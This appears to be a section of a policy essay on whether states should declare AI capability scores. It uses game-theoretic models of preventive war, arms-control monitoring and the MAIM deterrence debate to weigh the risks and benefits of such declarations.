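He illustrates hidden strength with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about 50% if it attacked at once. Those odds add up to far more than 100%, so at least one side was wrong. Russia kept refusing to compromise, and better information might have changed its mind. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made it harder for Japan to win.

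Fearon also shows that an announcement a state can make without effort or risk may have no effect. If a rival demanded less from every state that claimed to be strong, every state would claim to be strong, and the rival would learn nothing from the claim. A self-reported AI score has this weakness. It becomes informative only if a state with a different system would struggle to produce the same result, as with success on a cyber range that foreign observers built.

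Accurate information can also make war more likely. In the 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions it hoped would satisfy him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that it would rather fight him than give him what he wanted. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that when two states would each rather fight than give the other what it wants, war looks more likely as they learn more about each other.

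### Information that reassures can also help an attacker

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why states so often refuse the inspections that could end an expensive arms race. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If any monitoring thorough enough to deter cheating would also reveal too much, no agreement is possible.

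States need more monitoring when cheating can succeed quickly, as a simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's calculation shows. Suppose keeping an agreement is worth 2 units more to a state than having none, and secretly acquiring a decisive system would be worth 6 more than having none.

- If a secret project has a 10% chance of succeeding in a given period, its expected gain is 0.6. To deter it, the state must face at least a 30% chance of losing the agreement. A successful project gives itself away, which accounts for 10 of those 30 points, so monitoring must catch about 22% of the projects that have not yet succeeded.
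- If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the expected gain is 1.2, and the chance of losing the agreement must be at least 60%. Monitoring must now catch half of the projects that have not yet succeeded.

If AI research speeds up, states that agree to limit it will therefore need to show each other more.

A state can refuse inspections even when it has little to hide. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which they could count by espionage without inspectors.

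Coe and Vaynman also treat voluntary reports as a form of monitoring, and warn that readers may infer things the state did not mean to disclose. Their theory is about agreements that limit arms, but a declaration alone limits nothing, so a state that makes one accepts some of that risk without getting any restraint from its rival in return.

An index score for a released model resembles the warship case, because rivals can test the model themselves. An unreleased model's score alone would hardly help an attacker, but checking it might, because foreign testers would need access to the system and could pick up clues about how its developers built it. Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar point about espionage in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), arguing that a government that spies on a rival's AI progress can use what it learns to catch up.

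The problem is worse for cyber scores, because evidence detailed enough to convince a sceptical rival would probably also help that rival protect its own networks. Cyber weapons are also hard to limit by agreement. Coe and Vaynman contrast them with warships, which are large and easy to tell apart from civilian ships.

Scores for how much a system helps beginners with biology are the easiest to share, because they have almost no military use for a rival and governments can exchange them without revealing the test questions. A finding that a system could help design novel weapons is riskier to share, because a rival's weapons programme might learn from it that the approach works.

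The trade-off also differs between countries. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a closed state whose military runs the relevant sites than for one with a free press and civilian owners. By that reasoning, China would have more to lose than the United States. But American AI companies' methods are valuable secrets despite civilian ownership, so the US government would have good reason to worry too.

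### When a declared trend could make war pay

Fearon's other reason for war is that states cannot always trust each other to keep an agreement. This can lead to preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival grows stronger. It can happen even when both states agree completely about who is stronger now and who will be stronger later, because the rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength to demand more. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it expects to have to accept a bad peace later, even if it does not fear a later attack.

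A simplified version has two periods, and in each one the states divide something worth 1. The declining state would win a war in the first period with probability p and a war in the second with probability p − d, so d is the shift in power. The winner of a first-period war takes everything in both periods. Whoever wins, the declining state loses c₁ by fighting and the rising state loses c₂.

- War now is worth 2p − c₁ to the declining state.
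- In peace, it can get at most 1 in the first period, if the rising state gives up everything.
- In the second period, it can get at most p − d + c₂, because the rising state would rather fight than concede more.

War now therefore pays if 2p − c₁ is greater than 1 + p − d + c₂, which simplifies to

p + d − 1 > c₁ + c₂

Suppose the declining state has a 0.8 chance of winning a war now, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. War now is worth 1.5 to the declining state. If its chance of winning will later fall by 0.5, peace is worth at most 1.4 to it, so it attacks. If the fall is 0.3, peace can be worth up to 1.6, so the rising state can offer it enough to prevent an attack.

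Now suppose the declining state does not know which shift is coming.

- If it thinks the larger shift has a 60% chance, peace is worth at most 1.48 on average, and it attacks. Convincing evidence that the shift is only 0.3 would prevent the war.
- If it thinks the larger shift has a 40% chance, peace is worth up to 1.52, and it holds back. Convincing evidence that the shift is 0.5 would start the war.

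Declaring a modest lead calms a rival that had feared a large one, but declaring a steep trend is dangerous if the rival had thought it unlikely. A state with a steep trend would also want its rivals to think the trend is modest, so they would believe a reassuring declaration only if they could check it. If states with modest leads could prove it and usually did, a state that stayed silent would start to look dangerous.

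A lasting shift is more dangerous than the two-period example suggests. Powell finds that if states care about the future almost as much as the present, war is worthwhile when the shift, multiplied by the share of value that survives the war, exceeds the share destroyed. If war destroys 20%, a permanent shift of just over 0.25 is enough. If it destroys more than half, no shift is large enough.

A nuclear war would probably destroy far more than half of what the two sides were fighting over, so a declared AI score is unlikely to make a rival government see one as worthwhile. Less destructive responses are more plausible. Coe and Vaynman include limited strikes, sanctions and a matching arms build-up among the actions a worried state might take. A government alarmed by the trend in a rival's scores could also sabotage the rival's data centres or speed up its own AI programme.

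High cyber scores could also be dangerous because a rival might infer that whoever attacks first has a large advantage. In Fearon's model, no peaceful settlement is stable if striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. With combined costs of 0.2, that would happen if a state won 65% of the wars it started but only 35% of those its rival started. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large and thinks they more often make other disputes harder to settle.

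No declaration would include d, so analysts would have to estimate it from AI scores, and they could easily disagree about how. Suppose a rival is on course to pull ahead by 30 points on a capability index. An analyst who thinks every ten points lowers the chance of winning by 0.1 would calculate a shift of 0.3, and the country in the example would stay at peace. Another analyst using the same declared scores, but who thinks every ten points lowers it by 0.2, would calculate a shift of 0.6 and recommend attacking.

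A rising state could reduce the danger of preventive war by limiting its own growth. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains, which reduced the incentive to attack. A state declaring a steep trend might similarly offer to cap its largest training runs or share some of the benefits with its rival. The rival would have to be able to check that the state kept its word. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise to show restraint in the Balkans later.

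### Threats to disrupt a rival's AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that fears of this kind would lead to sabotage. According to the paper, if one state tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would disrupt the project. They would use covert sabotage or open cyberattacks if possible, and physically attack its data centres as a last resort. States would hold back because they expected this response, an arrangement the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

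For MAIM to work, rivals must know how far a project has got. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research fully autonomously. AI that assists human researchers does not cross it. The most relevant declared score would therefore be the share of AI research done with no human involved, which Anthropic put at zero in August. If rivals could verify a zero, they would have less reason to attack on a false alarm.

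Several critics doubt that the triggers are clear enough. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that states would often struggle to tell who had attacked them. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a 2025 commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr for the research organisation RAND, warns that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks.

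The RAND commentary also questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. A state that expects sabotage to succeed 70% of the time still has a 30% chance of building the system if it continues, but no chance if it stops.

Arnold argues that Hendrycks and colleagues rely too heavily on computing power, chips and data centres as signs of a rival's progress. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised US policymakers with R1, a model it had built with far less computing infrastructure than leading American models needed, partly by using better algorithms. This supports declaring test scores, which would reflect better algorithms as well as more chips. But testers can only score a system that exists, and Arnold also warns in AI Frontiers that a breakthrough might come too suddenly for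 rivals to detect in time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, and want governments to clarify their red lines through regular talks. They answer the objection that recursion might take only days or weeks by saying that most projections give months to years.

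The power-grid comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a blackout but outsiders cannot see how much of a laboratory's research AI is doing. That share can also rise gradually, with no single step that looks like crossing a line. Talks could help reduce this vagueness, and declared scores could give negotiators something specific to discuss.

The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to lie, because a government that reports rapid progress may expect to be attacked. Arnold thinks a state in China's position could rationally spread false information to make itself look less advanced. MAIM would therefore depend on accurate information that states could be attacked for providing. Declarations would probably be more honest if governments agreed to respond to a high score with talks first.

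*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes instead, which would be dangerously unstable.

Other researchers want to make falling behind less frightening. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In the two-period example, resilience makes d smaller. A country confident that its networks, economy and nuclear forces could withstand a few years of a rival's lead has less reason to attack when it reads a high score.

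### What the scores miss about military power

A rival could misjudge the shift in power because AI scores are poor measures of military strength. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) identify four contests in which AI could change warfare: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. Of these, only cyber offence closely matches a score that governments now publish. A rival might infer from a general index which country could write better software for finding submarines, but not whether either country had found any.

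They also suggest that the US military may have to change how it operates to take advantage of AI. Michael Horowitz similarly argues that adopting good-enough systems quickly and widely matters, as well as having the best one. Suppose two countries' armed forces each have 1,000 intelligence reports to analyse a day.

- Country A's system handles 80% of reports correctly, but only a tenth of its units use it, so it correctly analyses 80 reports a day.
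- Country B's system handles only 60% correctly, but half of its units use it, so it correctly analyses 300.

On a declared score, A would look stronger.

Jeff Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, has made a related argument about economic power. He argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread a new general-purpose technology widely through their economies, and that these were not always the leading inventors. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) adds governance, talent, data and computing power to the factors that determine military competitiveness. Data could be decisive for a narrow task such as recognising a particular radar signal, because a modest model trained on thousands of secret recordings might easily beat a leading general model trained on none.

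A military could also keep such a model out of its country's declaration. Governments could agree to declare secret military systems, but rivals would have little chance of discovering one that a government left out, because a model that runs on a few racks of computers inside a military base is much easier to hide than a shipyard.

Declaring adoption and computing power alongside the score would give rivals a better estimate, but it would also give them much more information useful in a war. An opponent's planners would like to know how many copies of a system a country can run and which units depend on it. A general index score is fairly safe to declare partly because it reveals so little about either.

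A steep general trend is also less alarming than it looks, because adoption takes time. If an army needs three years to put a new system into service, a rival that falls behind on an index has some time to respond before the balance of power shifts. Cyber units can probably adopt a new system much faster, so a rival would get less warning from cyber scores.

### What each side might want from talks

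Some former American officials value talks with China largely for what the United States could learn. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, who oversaw export control matters at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She said in July that talking to Chinese officials shows where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed. She argued that a country that shuts itself out loses the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

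A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to say less. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this reaction, since it holds that a state will not disclose information it expects its rival to use against it. American officials would have the same reason to say less, because Chinese officials would presumably be looking for weaknesses too.

Beijing may also worry that declared scores would help Washington hold China back. Chinese officials have long complained that American restrictions on advanced chips are meant to contain China's development. If China declared a low score, Washington could conclude that the restrictions work and should stay, as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations did from DeepSeek V4's weakness. If the score were high, Washington might tighten the restrictions.

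An agreement to stop development at a danger threshold could raise the same suspicion. If American systems had already passed the threshold and Chinese ones had not, a freeze would preserve the American lead, and Beijing might see the safety argument as an excuse. Beijing would have less reason to object if the agreement let the trailing country keep developing its systems and required any country whose systems crossed the threshold to adopt protections, such as better security or limits on access.
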